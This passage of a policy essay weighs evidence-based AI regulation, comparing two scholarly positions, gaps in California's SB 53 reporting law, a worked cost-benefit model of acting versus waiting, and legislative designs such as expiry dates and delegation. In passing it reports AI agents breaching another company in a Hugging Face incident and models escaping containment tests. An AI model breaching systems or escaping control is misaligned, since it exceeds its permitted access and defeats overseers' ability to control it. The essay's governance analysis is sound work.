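- risk assessments by independent outsiders;
- plans to reduce risks to society;
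- monitoring after release;
- security measures;
- computing resources;
- any procedures for shutting a model down.

The other six goals are government AI institutes, access to these documents for officials and (with redactions) the public, power for courts to compare developers' documents, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. When Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals and Britain met one, by having an institute. No jurisdiction gave courts the power to compare documents.

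They say legislators need not wait to adopt such rules. That goes slightly too far, because a rule about process can still depend on measurement. Independent risk assessments, for example, need assessors, who are still scarce.

In July 2025 twenty scholars published a paper in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He also acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to block governance. The twenty include Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who led Newsom's expert group, so California's approach to disclosure has much in common with the paper's.

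Both papers recommend that developers reveal more about their safety practices and that outsiders test models. They differ more on whether to require testing and how far to rely on compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues list independent assessment among the duties a government can impose, while the *Science* paper recommends incentives for testing before release. Casper and colleagues defend using compute thresholds to impose light duties, but the *Science* paper warns against relying on them absolutely. It also recommends that governments help scientists reach consensus. Casper and colleagues are more suspicious of calls for consensus, because industries such as tobacco have used them to delay rules.

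Casper and colleagues are more critical of an earlier article, published in 2024 by 17 scholars who all later co-wrote the *Science* paper. The article said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues objected that its milestones were too vague to act on and that five authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The *Science* paper does list such ties. The two groups' positions are closer in practice than this criticism suggests, since Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules.

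### Whether laws can produce the evidence

The idea the two groups share is a law whose main product is information. Such a law can use four tools:

- Disclosure makes developers explain how they test their models and manage risks.
- Incident reports tell officials what went wrong in use.
- Researcher protection lets outsiders try to break a model's safeguards in good faith, which developers' terms of service often forbid, without losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit.
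- Evaluator access lets qualified outsiders run their own tests, including on models that the public cannot use.

Companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help an opponent in court. Unless the law requires companies to document risks, some of the evidence legislators are waiting for may never exist.

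California's SB 53 was meant to ease the dilemma in this way, but it did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported. A state official said at a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that under the law, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned the details of the attack from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

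*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, identifies a wider problem. Recent incidents were revealed by the AI companies themselves, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

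These failures had little to do with evaluation science. Anyone can recognise a break-in at another company without a benchmark, and legislators could have made it reportable in one sentence. SB 53 has other, similar gaps. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months, but a clause quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lets them set another "reasonable schedule". The state must send its incident report to the legislature and governor, but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack.

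A deeper objection is that disclosure may record poor measurements without improving them. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) complains that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and consistently underestimate threats. Bengio and colleagues say the reporting rules are too new for anyone to know how useful they are.

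The objection is largely right about disclosure alone. Disclosure becomes more useful if developers must also publish the conditions of a test, such as how long outside testers had and what access they got, as the *Science* paper recommends. If a report states that testers found no dangerous capability but had four days and could not turn off the model's safeguards, readers know to give the result little weight.

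The other three tools can improve measurement directly. Evaluators with access can run a better test than the developer did, and protected researchers can look for failures the developer missed. An incident report can expose a bad test, for example when a model breaks out after passing its containment test. A law that relies on disclosure alone would probably produce many documents but improve measurement slowly.

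### A small decision model

Suppose a rule costs 10 units over one year. The risk it addresses has a 0.2 probability of being real and, if real, will cause 100 units of harm that year. The rule prevents a fraction *e* of that harm. Its expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 × *e* = 20*e*, so the benefit of acting now exceeds the cost if *e* is greater than 0.5.

Weak measurement makes a rule less valuable by lowering *e*. If the rule stops models that fail a test, and the test catches models responsible for 40% of the harm, the rule is worth 8 and costs 10. If the test catches models responsible for 80% of the harm, the rule is worth 16. A poor test can also raise the cost by blocking harmless models, but this example holds the cost fixed for simplicity.

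Better tests can change the decision only for legislators between two positions. Since *e* cannot exceed 1, a legislator who puts the probability below 0.1 should reject this rule even with a perfect test. One who expects harm of 1,000 should accept it if it prevents more than 5% of that harm. The cost matters just as much, since a reporting duty that costs 1 also needs to prevent only 5% of the original harm.

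Now suppose the risk continues from year to year, and everyone learns after one year whether it is real. If legislators can repeal the rule immediately, acting now affects only the first year, so the answer stays the same. If repeal takes an extra year, there is a 0.8 probability that the country pays another 10 for no benefit, an expected waste of 8.

But a legislature that is slow to repeal rules may be slow to pass them too. If adopting the rule after the evidence arrives also takes an extra year, acting now has the further advantage of having the rule in place in the second year if the risk is real. This advantage is worth 0.2 × (100*e* − 10), or 20*e* − 2.

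| What happens after the first year | Acting now pays if | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can repeal or adopt the rule at once | 20*e* > 10 | 0.5 |
| Repeal takes one extra year | 20*e* > 10 + 8 | 0.9 |
| Repeal takes two extra years | 20*e* > 10 + 16 | None; even a perfect rule fails |
| Repeal and adoption each take one extra year | 20*e* + (20*e* − 2) > 10 + 8 | 0.5 |

The difficulty of repealing a rule is therefore a strong reason to wait only if passing the rule later would be easier than removing it. Supporters of waiting seldom argue that it would be, and California's experience gives some reason to doubt it, because the audit clause there was dropped and has not yet been restored.

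The answer changes again if evidence arrives only when a law compels it. Waiting then produces no evidence, so a legislature that rejects the rule this year will face the same choice next year. Suppose adopting the rule reveals whether the risk is real and legislators can repeal it immediately. The rule is then worth 20*e* − 10 in the first year and 20*e* − 2 in the second, so its total value is positive if *e* exceeds 0.3.

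A cheap reporting law may do even better. Suppose it costs 1, prevents no harm, and shows after a year whether the risk is real, so that legislators adopt the full rule only if they need it. The total is then 20*e* − 3.

| Two-year value | If *e* = 0.4 | If *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting law first, full rule only if needed | 5 | 9 |
| Full rule at once | 4 | 12 |

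The legislature should begin with reporting if it has the weaker test and act at once if it has the better one. The table assumes that reporting settles the question, but it may well not. At *e* = 0.4, a successful reporting law allows a second-year gain of 6. The law itself imposes a loss of 1, so it is worth passing if its chance of success is greater than one in six. Requiring disclosure can therefore be worthwhile even if most of it turns out to be uninformative.

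All these numbers are invented, and real evidence rarely settles a question in a year. The model also treats harm as ending with the year. If an AI system's weights become public in the first year and keep causing damage, the benefit of early action is larger than the tables show.

### Designs between acting and waiting

Legislators can also pass a rule and limit the damage if it turns out to be wrong.

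| Design | If bad rules are hard to repeal | If evidence needs a law | Who can stall the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed start date | Allows repeal before anyone pays | Little help unless reporting starts earlier | Legislators, by moving the date |
| Automatic expiry | Ends a bad rule without a vote | Helps until the rule expires | Opponents, by blocking renewal |
| Duty conditional on a standard | Prevents a duty without an agreed test | Little help unless someone must produce the standard | Whoever writes or approves the standard |
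| Delegation to an agency | Lets officials correct the details | Helps if the agency can demand records | The agency |

A delayed start is useful only if somebody uses the time. Illinois gave prospective auditors a date to prepare for, but a delay without reporting or research mostly postpones the argument. A state can also move its dates earlier. After the 2026 incidents, Newsom told agencies to speed up work on California's two laws on AI auditors, and Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the due date for the criteria auditors must meet, eight months before the statutory deadline.

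Automatic expiry addresses the worst result in the decision model, in which even a perfect rule was not worth the risk of getting stuck with it. But supporters then have to win the same vote twice, and by the second vote a rule that has prevented harm may look unnecessary. Expiry suits an expensive rule that relies on a doubtful test better than it suits incident reporting, where a lapse would interrupt the record. The draft federal bill of June 2026 limited its override of state laws to three years, which at least shows that legislators will put an end date on something they are unsure about.

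If a duty begins only when a standard is ready, as the European Commission first proposed for high-risk systems, companies never have to meet a requirement nobody has defined. But anyone who can delay the standard can then delay the law, so the law also needs a date by which the duty begins even if the standard is unfinished. Legislators could instead make the duty depend on evidence of danger. The *Science* paper recommends agreeing beforehand which policy should follow from which evidence, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response. For example, a law might require stronger containment once an evaluator has shown that a developer's model can break out of a test environment. Current evaluators can supply that kind of proof.

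Delegating authority to an agency matters most when rules need to change quickly. Moses notes that a new California law ordinarily takes effect the following January, and that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. An agency could respond sooner if it already had the authority. But legislators removed such authority from SB 53, so California has to pass another law to correct a compute threshold that has stopped tracking capability.

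The November recommendations would give California's government much more discretion. An official does not need a precise score to order a shutdown after a model has escaped, but could still shut down a harmless system by mistake. A short time limit on the order and a quick appeal would reduce the harm from such a mistake. A cap on recursive self-improvement is harder to enforce, because someone would have to measure AI's share of the research before any visible harm occurred.

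Legislators can combine different designs in one bill. They could require incident reporting and evaluator access immediately, let an agency revise the thresholds, and attach an expiry date to any release limit. This would allow time to use evidence from the reporting and evaluations to improve the test before legislators had to decide whether to renew the limit.
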